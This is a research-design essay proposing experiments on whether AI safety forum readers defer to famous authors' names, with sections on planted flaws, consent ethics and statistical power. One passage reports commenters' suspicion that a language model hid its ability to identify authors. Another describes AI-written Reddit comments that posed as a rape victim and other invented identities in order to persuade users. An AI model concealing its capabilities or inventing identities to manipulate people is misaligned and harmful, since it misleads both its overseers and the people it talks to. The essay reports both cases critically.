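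LessWrong readers can already hide names and scores with a tool called the Anti-Kibitzer. A user wrote the first version after others complained that votes followed earlier votes and favoured high-status users. He soon found that several comments he had taken for Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that some good arguments came from people he had dismissed as trolls. Other users preferred to see names. One said that a particular author made good points but tended to skip complications, so he wanted to recognise that author's posts and criticise them differently. Another valued names because people sometimes consider an unwelcome opinion only when someone they respect holds it. A commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* tried hiding such signals, but lost much of the motivation to read anything and switched back about a week later.

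The Anti-Kibitzer can't serve as an experiment, because people who turn it on probably differ from those who don't. One user asked for a version that would record his votes with and without names, to learn about his own biases. If the software also randomized when names appeared, he would be running a small attribution experiment on himself.

### Who should take part

Researchers should recruit people who work on AI safety, readers of the three forums, and machine learning researchers outside the field. If authors' names influence all three groups equally, deference is not specific to AI safety readers. The forum readers should include recent arrivals, since Garfinkel worried about them most.

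The comparison is fair only if the participants know the names. Most machine learning researchers may not have heard of someone who is famous on LessWrong, in which case they would show no source effect even if they were no more independent-minded. Asking participants during the experiment whom they recognize would draw attention to the names, so a survey several weeks earlier could list 40 researchers and ask which ones each participant has heard of. It could also ask how worried participants are about AI and how likely they think each of 20 claims is to be true, including the few that the experiment will use. The names in the experiment can't affect these earlier answers.

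It would also help to include some authors who are famous in both fields, such as the several eminent machine learning researchers known for their views on AI risk. But the accusation against AI safety readers mostly concerns authors famous within AI safety, so the experiment needs some of them as well. The machine learning researchers taking part are a poor comparison group for these names. Adding a few texts on ordinary machine learning questions, by authors eminent in that field, would show how much these participants defer to their own field's celebrities.

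### Twelve arguments with and without a flaw

Researchers have already tested how people outside AI safety respond to its literature. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to the subject. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt scored highest on all three scales. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI was at or near the bottom of each. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and objected to philosophical or speculative approaches.

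The favourites were mostly technical pieces by machine learning researchers, so the pilot can't separate the effects of the author and the text. One person who read the results suspected that status explained many of the comments, because people tend to call a claim deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. He suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. One of the researchers agreed that status probably mattered but doubted they would have the money, time or access to participants to test it. The researcher also noted that a talk by Gates, who is not an AI researcher, had done surprisingly well.

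All participants also received the materials in the same order, so an early piece could have affected their opinion of later ones. A new experiment should use a random order. It should also use unpublished texts, because many AI safety readers will know the famous essays and who wrote them.

Twelve texts of about 500 words could cover six questions, with one text on each side. This balance matters because a reader who likes a conclusion may rate any argument for it highly. Each text needs a sound version and a version with a planted flaw, with the same conclusion in both.

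Suppose the sound version of a text reports that 30 of 40 models trained with a certain method concealed their mistakes, compared with 10 of 40 trained without it, and concludes that the method encourages concealment. The flawed version draws the same conclusion but reports only that 30 of the 40 models that concealed mistakes had been trained with the method. That figure doesn't support the conclusion if three-quarters of all the models tested had been trained with the method. A careful reader can find this flaw without looking anything up.

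Since reviewers and students in earlier experiments missed most planted flaws, about ten specialists with different views on AI risk should first read the texts without names and without knowing which versions are flawed. A pair of versions should stay in the experiment only if most of the specialists who read the flawed version find the flaw and consider it serious, and those who read the sound version find nothing comparable. A second pretest with ordinary readers can then screen out flaws that nearly everyone or nearly no one notices. Specialists who take part in the pretest can't take part in the experiment, which leaves fewer participants in an already small field.

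### Four true authors for each text

Huber and colleagues needed only two true authors for their manuscript. This test varies the author's opinions as well as fame, so each text needs four: a well-known researcher who is worried about AI risk, a well-known sceptic, and a little-known researcher from each camp. Any of the four can then truthfully be named alone as the contact author. Three teams could write four texts each, which would give the test six well-known authors instead of one. The result would then depend less on how readers feel about any one person.

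Every participant would read six texts, one on each question. Four would carry a name, one of each type, and two would carry none. A computer would choose the side, version and author at random, within these limits. One participant might receive the following set.

| Question | Text's answer | Author shown | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do tests before release show how a model will behave later? | No | Well-known, worried | Sound |
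| Can researchers detect deception by looking inside a model? | Yes | None | Flawed |
| Will AI systems that do AI research greatly speed up progress? | Yes | Little-known, sceptical | Flawed |
| Does letting anyone download a model make a catastrophe more likely? | No | Well-known, sceptical | Flawed |
| Would a pause in development make AI safer? | Yes | Little-known, worried | Sound |
| Can companies contain a model that tries to escape? | No | None | Sound |

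Readers can't be expected to know a little-known author's opinions, so each name should have a line under it summarizing what the author has argued about AI risk. The line should have the same format for every author and leave out prizes and employers, so that the only sign of an author's fame is the name itself.

Readers may trust an author from their own camp more, as voters do with parties. They may also be more impressed by authors who argue against their own usual position, such as a sceptic arguing that a danger is real. Because names from both camps appear on texts on both sides, researchers can separate these effects from each other and from the effect of fame.

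The hardest part may be getting every team member to contribute to every text. People usually argue better for what they believe, so a worried author may contribute little to a sceptical text. Naming someone as the contact author would be misleading if they had only corrected the punctuation. Each team would need to agree in advance on what counts as a real contribution, such as drafting or substantially revising part of every text. If the researchers can't recruit well-known people from both camps, they could still use pairs of authors from the same camp to test the effect of fame without misleading readers. But they then couldn't separate the effect of an author's opinions from the effect of differences between the texts.

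### What to ask readers

After reading each text, participants should again estimate the probability of the claim it addresses, for example that a widely used model will cause serious harm within three years in a way that earlier tests had missed. Researchers would compare this estimate with the one from the preliminary survey and count movement towards the text's conclusion as positive. A change from 30% to 42% would score 12 points for a text supporting the claim and −12 for a text opposing it.

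Participants should also rate, from 0 to 100, how well the reasoning supports the conclusion. This rating can reasonably differ from the probability they assign to the conclusion. Someone might think a text argues badly but still take a well-known author's support as a sign that better arguments exist. The author's name should then affect that reader's probability but hardly affect the rating.

After giving their ratings, participants should identify the weakest step in the argument. Asking for it earlier would prompt them to look for flaws they might otherwise have missed. Two graders who don't know which author each participant saw can then decide whether the answer identifies the planted flaw. The answers would show whether readers check a famous author's work less carefully, which Okike's experiment couldn't settle because reviewers found so few errors.

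Researchers can offer a longer version of the text and record whether the participant opens it, which is better evidence of interest than a rating. They should ask which authors participants noticed, and who participants think wrote the unnamed texts, only after participants have finished all six texts.

### When the prose gives away the author

AI safety readers may recognize an author from a favourite example or turn of phrase. Language models have made this problem worse. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, although it sometimes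 guessed other members of the same social circle. Its explanations for correct guesses were often nonsense.

Prolific journalists are easy to identify, but *Claude knows who you are* reports the same result for the prose of its own writer, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on gwern's website lists similar reports about other forum writers. Later tests were less consistent. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to guess far more often than its predecessor and never identified the same minor writer. Another user found that it failed to identify him from one text but named him from 500 words of another. Several commenters suspected that the model could still recognize authors but that its training discouraged it from saying so. Researchers therefore shouldn't conclude that a text is anonymous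 because one model failed to name its author.

Models can also identify people by what they write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, based on their posts but without names or other direct identifiers. The agents searched the web, at $1 to $4 per search, and correctly identified 67% of the users. About 90% of their guesses were right. These users had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, and a 500-word essay reveals much less than years of posts. Still, this is a good reason to leave personal stories and ideas the author is known for out of the texts.

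One editor should also rewrite all the texts in the same plain style. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that rewriting guided by the clues a model had used to identify authors made them harder to identify while preserving the text's meaning. Rewriting removes some of what makes a good writer persuasive, but it does so equally under every name, so it doesn't bias the comparison between names.

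Researchers can then test whether the rewriting worked. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of author identification, suggests asking models to choose from a fixed list of candidates and checking how well they do after paraphrasing. A model with no clues should pick any particular name from a list of 20 about 5% of the time. If several models pick one of a text's well-known authors much more often than that, the text needs more editing. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for judging whether two texts share an author, which researchers could use to compare the rewritten texts with the authors' published work.

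Participants could also ask an AI assistant to check the argument, and it might find the planted flaw for them. The experimenters should ask participants not to use one, and ask at the end whether they did. Some will use one anyway, so it would be better to run part of the experiment in person.

### Readers who guess the purpose or compare notes

Readers of forums about biased reasoning may well suspect a test of bias when some texts have authors' names and others don't, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. *An anchoring experiment results* describes a test of whether an irrelevant number would pull LessWrong readers' estimates towards it. Commenters were struck by how strong the effect was among people who knew what the test was about, though one doubted that many had tried hard to resist. When the bias concerns authors' names, some readers might instead overcorrect and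 mark famous authors down to prove their independence.

Researchers can truthfully describe the study as research on how people judge arguments about AI, without mentioning names. At the end, they can ask participants what they thought the study's purpose was. They can also analyse the first text separately, because at that point participants have seen at most one name and have nothing to compare it with. If the source effect appears on the first text and then fades, participants have probably guessed the purpose.

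Many AI safety researchers also know each other, and two colleagues who discuss the experiment may discover that the same essay came with different names. Giving everyone at an organization the same version, as Huber and colleagues did with universities, would prevent this. Forum readers are harder to group, so the experiment should last only a week or two, and participants should agree not to discuss the texts until it ends.

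### Leaving out an author or inventing one

False attribution would be much easier to arrange than a team of four authors. Experimenters could put any famous name on any text, as Javdani and Chang did with their statements by economists. But that would credit people with arguments they never made, and it would mislead even reasonable readers, because the named author's record would no longer be evidence about the text.

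Naming only one of four authors is a milder form of deception. The name is true, but readers may assume that this person wrote the text alone. Planted flaws make the deception worse, because the authors added them deliberately and readers can't use the authors' usual accuracy to judge the flawed text. Readers should therefore agree beforehand to receive incomplete information and texts that may contain errors.

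Other recent studies have obtained this kind of consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The consent form in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the conditions that promoted conspiracy theories received a correction before leaving. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) went further and told participants that simulated Reddit discussions were live. A university ethics board approved that study, which deceived only volunteers and posted nothing they wrote to Reddit.

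Running the experiment on the forums themselves would be more realistic. One forum user proposed posting similar texts on the EA Forum under randomly assigned pseudonyms, but admitted that this would mean experimenting on people without their consent. gwern did something similar when he planted comments on LessWrong. He had the post authors' consent, and he argued that the deception was harmless because a coin flip made praise and criticism equally likely. But the readers whose votes he was studying had not consented. When another LessWrong user offered to write a script that would vote at random, someone replied that he should be banned for it, even if it was an experiment.

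The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView shows how badly this can go. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments from about 34 accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. They used other models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, and tailored some of the comments accordingly. In 43% of the 1,532 comments later released, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience it didn't have. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. These false sources were invented to make the arguments more persuasive.

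The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said that the topic was important, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the insights important. A researcher at Cornell University countered that the study had damaged the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

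The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university's ethics committee said it planned to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities beforehand. The released comments don't show which experimental condition each belonged to, so other researchers can't easily use them to find out whether the false identities made a difference.

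Perhaps the Zurich study couldn't have worked with disclosure, but that wouldn't excuse testing AI safety readers without their consent, because volunteers on a separate website can agree in advance. The ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first. A commenter on that article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking a community whether it accepts a general kind of secrecy when revealing the details would ruin a study. Researchers could ask the moderators of LessWrong and the EA Forum this before recruiting there. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also condemn the Zurich study in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they don't reject all experiments on online communities.

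### Debriefing and the authors' permission

Participants should learn about the planted flaws as soon as they finish, so that nobody leaves persuaded by a bad argument. If they also learned immediately that the experiment was about names, they might tell people who hadn't yet taken part. Researchers could send the full explanation, including the four author names used for each text, after the last participant has finished. Anyone who objects should then be able to withdraw their answers. The consent form should tell participants to expect this second message.

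The authors need protection too. If a screenshot of a flawed argument circulated under their name, it could embarrass a well-known researcher, and a little-known one has less of an established reputation to counter it. Each author should approve both versions of every text and agree in writing to appear as its only named author. Authors should also know that the experiment may show that their names lower readers' ratings. The experimenters can avoid ranking authors publicly by reporting results for well-known and little-known authors as groups. They would have to promise this before the experiment begins, because readers will want to know whose name had the largest effect.

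## Sample size, analysis and the reading of results

In the simplest version of the experiment, each person rates one text, and a coin flip decides whether they see a well-known or a little-known author's name. To detect a source effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 250 readers in each group. If ratings from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect would be 5 points. A less mainstream source had an effect of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on economists.

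The readers needed in each group depend on the effect $d$, measured in standard deviations:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the experiment's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80%. Because the formula squares $d$, an effect half as large requires four times as many readers.

Recruiting 500 AI safety readers would be hard, and the experiment would test only one text. If each person reads several texts, researchers get more ratings from fewer people, but they have to account for differences between the texts.

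### Why the number of texts matters

A famous name may help one text a great deal and another hardly at all, as happened with the economists' statements. The effect of party labels also varies from issue to issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, tested 34 American policy issues and reanalysed earlier data. The effect plausibly varied a third to two-thirds as much between issues as it did between published studies. An experimenter who uses only two texts might happen to choose two for which the name matters unusually much. Recruiting more readers wouldn't reveal this, because they would all read the same two texts.

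Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to include this uncertainty. They treat both the readers and the texts as samples from larger groups that researchers want to learn about. If $N$ readers each rate $k$ of $M$ texts, half under each kind of name, the variance of the estimated source effect is roughly

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{Nk} + \frac{v}{M} + \frac{w}{N}$$

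$v$ is the variance of the source effect across texts, $w$ is its variance across readers, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance left in the ratings after allowing for generous readers and generally well-liked texts. Adding readers reduces the first and last terms, but only adding texts reduces $v/M$. The smallest effect the experiment can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 times the square root of the total.

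Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.6, $v$ is 0.0225 and $w$ is 0.04, with ratings scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The source effect then has a standard deviation of 0.15 across texts and 0.2 across readers. These values are guesses, which a pilot study could improve.

| Readers | Texts in the experiment | Texts each person reads | Smallest detectable source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
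| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 12 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 12 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 24 | 6 | 0.16 |

With two texts, having ten times as many readers would hardly help, while spreading the same amount of reading over twelve texts would help much more. Once there are twelve texts and each person reads six, doubling the readers would help about as much as doubling the texts, and would probably be easier, since each text needs four authors.

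The figures for two texts are also too optimistic, because two texts give almost no information about how much the source effect varies between texts. Judd and colleagues warn that with few texts, power can level off far below 100% no matter how many people take part.

An analysis that ignores the variation between texts would often find an effect that doesn't exist in general. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes this as a common and largely neglected error in psychology. With the values above, two texts and 200 readers, this error would produce a significant source effect about 24% of the time even if the average effect across all such texts were zero. With 2,000 readers, the rate would be about 65%, because the peculiarities of those two texts would be measured more precisely.

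In the design proposed for AI safety readers, two of each person's six texts carry no author's name. That leaves four for comparing well-known with little-known authors, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.18 to about 0.20. This small loss of sensitivity is worth accepting because the unnamed texts make it possible to measure the gain from a well-known name separately from the penalty for a little-known one.

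The small number of author teams is a bigger problem. Three teams would each write four texts, so the same few names would recur. If half of the variation between texts came from the teams' names, the smallest detectable effect would rise to about 0.25. Having six teams write two texts each would lower it to about 0.22 without adding any texts. If researchers can't recruit that many teams, they should limit their conclusions to the teams they tested.

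### Interactions need many more readers

Several questions about AI safety readers concern interactions, such as whether a famous name helps flawed arguments more than sound ones. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why these are hard to measure. To estimate an average source effect, researchers compare two halves of the data. To estimate the interaction, they compare two differences, each based on half as much data, which doubles the margin of error. If the interaction is also half as large as the source effect, its ratio to its margin of error is only a quarter as large. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 16 times as many readers to bring that ratio back up.

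An experiment with 80% power to detect the source effect would have only 10% power to detect such an interaction. If the estimated interaction were significant, it would on average be more than three times too large. The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the source effect requires four times the sample needed for the source effect, and detecting one twice as large requires the same sample as the source effect.

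Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives a similar example for a follow-up study. If 100 people were enough to show that a famous name helps a sound text, it would take 800 to show that the effect is 70% smaller for a flawed one.

With 200 readers and twelve texts, the AI safety experiment could detect an interaction of about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting one of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,900 readers, probably more than the field could supply, and that assumes the interaction is the same for every text. If it varied between texts as much as the source effect does, twelve texts would be too few, however many readers took part.

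With 200 AI safety readers and 200 machine learning researchers, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.22 or more between the two groups' source effects. It could therefore show that AI safety readers are much more deferential, for example with a source effect of 0.45 against 0.20, but could easily miss a moderate difference.

Using serious flaws that many readers can find would make the interaction larger. Researchers can also test directly whether a famous name changes the share of readers who find the flaw. In this experiment, around 400 readings would be of flawed texts with a name, half of them under well-known names. That would be enough to detect a fall from about 50% to 36%. If the effect varies between texts, the fall would need to be slightly larger to be detected.

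### The analysis plan

Researchers should preregister the experiment by publishing a dated analysis plan before they collect any data. The plan could name three main tests: the source effect on ratings of the reasoning, the source effect on readers' probabilities, and the argument effect on ratings of the reasoning. It should list only a few interactions and label everything else exploratory. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025) reviews research on effects that differ between groups or treatments and warns that many reported differences proved false, exaggerated or impossible to replicate.

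A plan would also prevent researchers from choosing groups after seeing the results, as happened when Manzoor and colleagues combined their seven status bands into three. And it should rule out claiming an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't, a common mistake that Data Colada describes. A source effect could be significant among forum readers and just miss significance among machine learning researchers even though the two effects were nearly equal.

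The main analysis would use a mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects together with how much they vary between readers and between texts. For the texts that carry a name, the rating that reader $i$ gives text $j$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{ij} + \beta_2 A_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}A_{ij} + (a_i + b_i S_{ij}) + (c_j + d_j S_{ij}) + e_{ij}$$

$S_{ij}$ is ½ for a well-known author and −½ for a little-known one, and $A_{ij}$ is ½ for the sound version and −½ for the flawed one. The average source effect is then $\beta_1$, the average argument effect is $\beta_2$ and the interaction is $\beta_3$. Some readers give higher ratings than others ($a_i$) or respond more to names ($b_i$), and some texts get higher ratings ($c_j$) or gain more from a famous name ($d_j$). The variances of $d_j$, $b_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are $v$, $w$ and $\sigma^2$ in the earlier formula. Further terms can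 show whether it matters if the author shares the reader's view of AI risk. A similar model that includes the unnamed texts would give the gain and the penalty.

If researchers coded flawed texts as 0 and sound ones as 1, instead of −1/2 and 1/2, $\beta_1$ would be the source effect on flawed texts alone. A commenter on the blog post about interactions describes a published hospital study in which researchers misread this kind of coefficient. They concluded that leadership helped hospitals in general learn from safety incidents, although their estimates showed an effect only in small hospitals.

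Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every source of variation that the data can support, and dropping the most complicated ones only if the software can't fit the model. Because the formulas here are approximations, researchers should simulate the whole experiment before recruiting anyone.

### Readers who recognize the author

Some readers of an unnamed text will work out who wrote it. The main analysis should still keep every reader in the group the computer assigned them to, because excluding those who identify the author would remove the best-informed readers from the no-name arm but leave similar readers in the other groups. If more than a fifth of the readers in the no-name arm correctly name one of a text's authors, researchers can drop that text from every group, which keeps the groups comparable.

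Exclusions are safer when they are based on information collected before the experiment. The preliminary survey could identify people who have worked with one of the authors, so that they aren't given that author's texts. A separate analysis could cover only the participants who said in that survey that they had heard of the well-known authors.

### When a null result means something

If the source effect isn't significant, readers may have ignored the names, or the experiment may have been too small. Researchers often overlook the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a social psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant result.

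An equivalence test requires researchers to decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter. They might set the bounds at −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 points either way on the rating scale. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the source effect lies within those bounds, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. The table shows how this would work with 200 readers and twelve texts.

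| Estimated source effect | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 | −0.12 to 0.16 | Too small to matter |
| 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.26 | Inconclusive |
| 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.44 | Real, and possibly large enough to matter |

A real effect can also be too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an invented example in which two groups' moods differ by 0.32 points, and differences of less than half a point in either direction count as too small to matter. The result is inconclusive with 15 people in each group, but with 200 in each, the same difference is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than half a point.

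Lakens calculates how many readers an experiment needs when each person rates one text. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond bounds of 0.3 requires 191 readers per group. Bounds of 0.2 require 429, and bounds of 0.1 require 1,713. With 200 readers and twelve texts, the AI safety experiment could use bounds of about 0.21.

When researchers have no other basis for setting the bounds, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. This is practical, but it means researchers running a small experiment can dismiss effects they would take seriously in a larger one. For AI safety readers, it would be better to ask forum moderators and research organizations beforehand how large an effect would persuade them to hide authors' names.

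### What each pattern would suggest

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Argument effect, with the source effect within the equivalence bounds | Readers judged these texts by their content |
| Source effect only where flaws are hard to find | Readers relied on the name when they couldn't check the argument, which is probably reasonable |
| Equal source effect on sound and flawed texts | Readers may like status as such, if many of them found the flaws |
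| More readers find the flaw under a famous name | Readers check well-known authors more closely |
| Fewer readers find the flaw under a famous name | Readers trust well-known authors and check them less |
| The name affects what people choose to read but not how they judge it | Readers use names to ration their time and then judge for themselves |

If only the argument has an effect, the accusation that AI safety readers follow prominent names would be much weaker, at least for texts like these. But the average effect of a famous name could also be zero because some readers favour such names while others mark them down. The estimate of $w$ would help to show this, although it would be rough with four named texts per reader.

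The second pattern requires a measure of how hard each flaw is to find, which the pretest with ordinary readers can provide. Readers might miss a flaw because they lack a fact or aren't thinking hard enough. Tappin and McKay found that information weakened the influence of party labels and that extra thinking did not. To run a similar test with the flawed text about models that concealed their mistakes, researchers could tell a random half of its readers that three-quarters of all the models had been trained with the method in question. If the source effect shrinks among those readers, the others were probably using the name to fill a gap in the evidence.

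If the source effect is equal for sound and flawed texts, the result is ambiguous until we know how many readers found the flaws. In the earlier example of reasonable deference, the source effect was about 10 points for a sound text and 4 for a flawed one, because 60% of readers caught the flaw. If only 10% caught it, the effect on the flawed text would be 9 points, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from 10. Comparing only the readers who found the flaw wouldn't solve this, because the author's name may have influenced who found it.

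If readers look harder for flaws in famous authors' work, a well-known name could lower the rating of a flawed text. This would help accuracy, since influential errors do more damage, but little-known authors would get less useful criticism. If fewer readers instead find the flaw under a famous name, that would be the most worrying result for a community that depends on its members to catch mistakes, even though each reader might be saving time sensibly, given the author's record.

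The last pattern could also disadvantage little-known authors, because fewer people would read their good arguments even if those who did judged them fairly. Forums would have to change how they present posts to people deciding what to read, since hiding names while people rate texts wouldn't help.

### Comparing readers with their own estimates

To find out whether readers gave the names too much weight, researchers need to know how large an effect would have been reasonable. They can get an estimate from the readers.

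The preliminary survey could ask participants how many out of 100 short arguments by each listed researcher would contain a serious flaw. In the experiment, participants would also estimate the chance that each text contains a serious flaw, before answering the question about its weakest step. The planted flaws show how often participants catch one. These numbers are enough to calculate, as described earlier, the risk that an argument contains a serious flaw even though it looks sound.

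Suppose a participant thinks that 10% of a well-known author's arguments and 20% of a little-known author's are seriously flawed, and that people like this participant catch half of these flaws. When an argument looks sound, the participant should put the chance of a serious flaw at about 5% for the well-known author and 11% for the little-known one. The name should change the estimate by about 6 percentage points. If the average change among such participants is 15 points, they are giving the name more weight than their own beliefs justify.

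Each person sees a text under only one name, so researchers can compare the two shifts only across groups of readers. They could sort participants by the reasonable shift that their survey answers imply, and fit a line:

$$\text{observed shift} = \alpha + \lambda \times \text{reasonable shift}$$

If all deference is reasonable, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1. A $\lambda$ above 1 suggests that people defer more than is reasonable. A positive $\alpha$ means that the famous name helps even among people who think both authors are wrong equally often, which suggests that they favor status itself.

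Noise from careless survey answers could be mistaken for a liking for status. Suppose everyone is perfectly reasonable, the average shift is 6 points, and half of the variation in the calculated shifts is noise. The fitted line would have a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 3 points, even though nobody cares about status. Asking the question twice, some weeks apart, would let researchers estimate the noise and correct for it.

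Readers are told in the consent form that the texts may contain errors. A reader who takes this seriously has less reason to rely on the author's usual record, so the calculated shift is probably an upper limit on what is reasonable. The limit applies only if readers' beliefs about the authors are correct, because someone who wrongly believes that famous people hardly ever make mistakes would stay within it while deferring far too much. Researchers could partly check those beliefs by asking specialists to look for flaws in a sample of each author's past arguments, with the names removed.

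### A version for the forums

Forum users could also take part while reading real posts. Volunteers would install a modified version of LessWrong's tool for hiding names and scores. It would leave authors' names out of the list of posts, so the names couldn't affect which posts volunteers chose to read. When a volunteer opened a new post, the software would randomly show or hide the author's name, with a separate random choice for each volunteer and post. The volunteer would then rate the post privately before seeing its karma or comments. In a separate part of the experiment, the software could show names in the list to some volunteers and record which posts they opened.

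Each post would serve as its own comparison, since some volunteers would rate it with the author's name and others without. Researchers could measure how much a well-known author's name raises ratings and how much a little-known author's name lowers them, without assuming that the two groups write equally good posts. If 150 volunteers each rated 20 posts, and a quarter of those ratings went to 50 posts by well-known authors, the experiment could detect a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations. It would use private ratings because karma is so noisy.

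gwern's trial on LessWrong ended with only 17 posts. He had planned to continue for a year, but stopped after about six months, partly because the work of making his second account look genuine was discouraging him from posting. Software that ran by itself would avoid this burden, and it wouldn't deceive anyone. Hiding names separately for each volunteer would also reduce the competition between authors that complicated the ChangeMyView experiment, where everyone saw the same hidden or visible totals.

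The forum version has no planted flaws, so it can't measure an argument effect or how well readers check what they read. It also can't put a little-known author's name on a well-known author's post. Regular readers will recognize many authors anyway, which would make the measured effects too small, especially for the best-known authors. Volunteers who install such a tool are probably more worried about bias than most users, which may also make the measured effects too small.

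Volunteers might be more likely to skip rating posts that carry one kind of name, so the researchers should report how many people opened each post and how many of them rated it, with and without the name. A year later, they could ask specialists to assess the posts without names and see which set of ratings had been more accurate. If the ratings from volunteers who saw the names were more accurate, that would be good evidence that the names had helped them judge.
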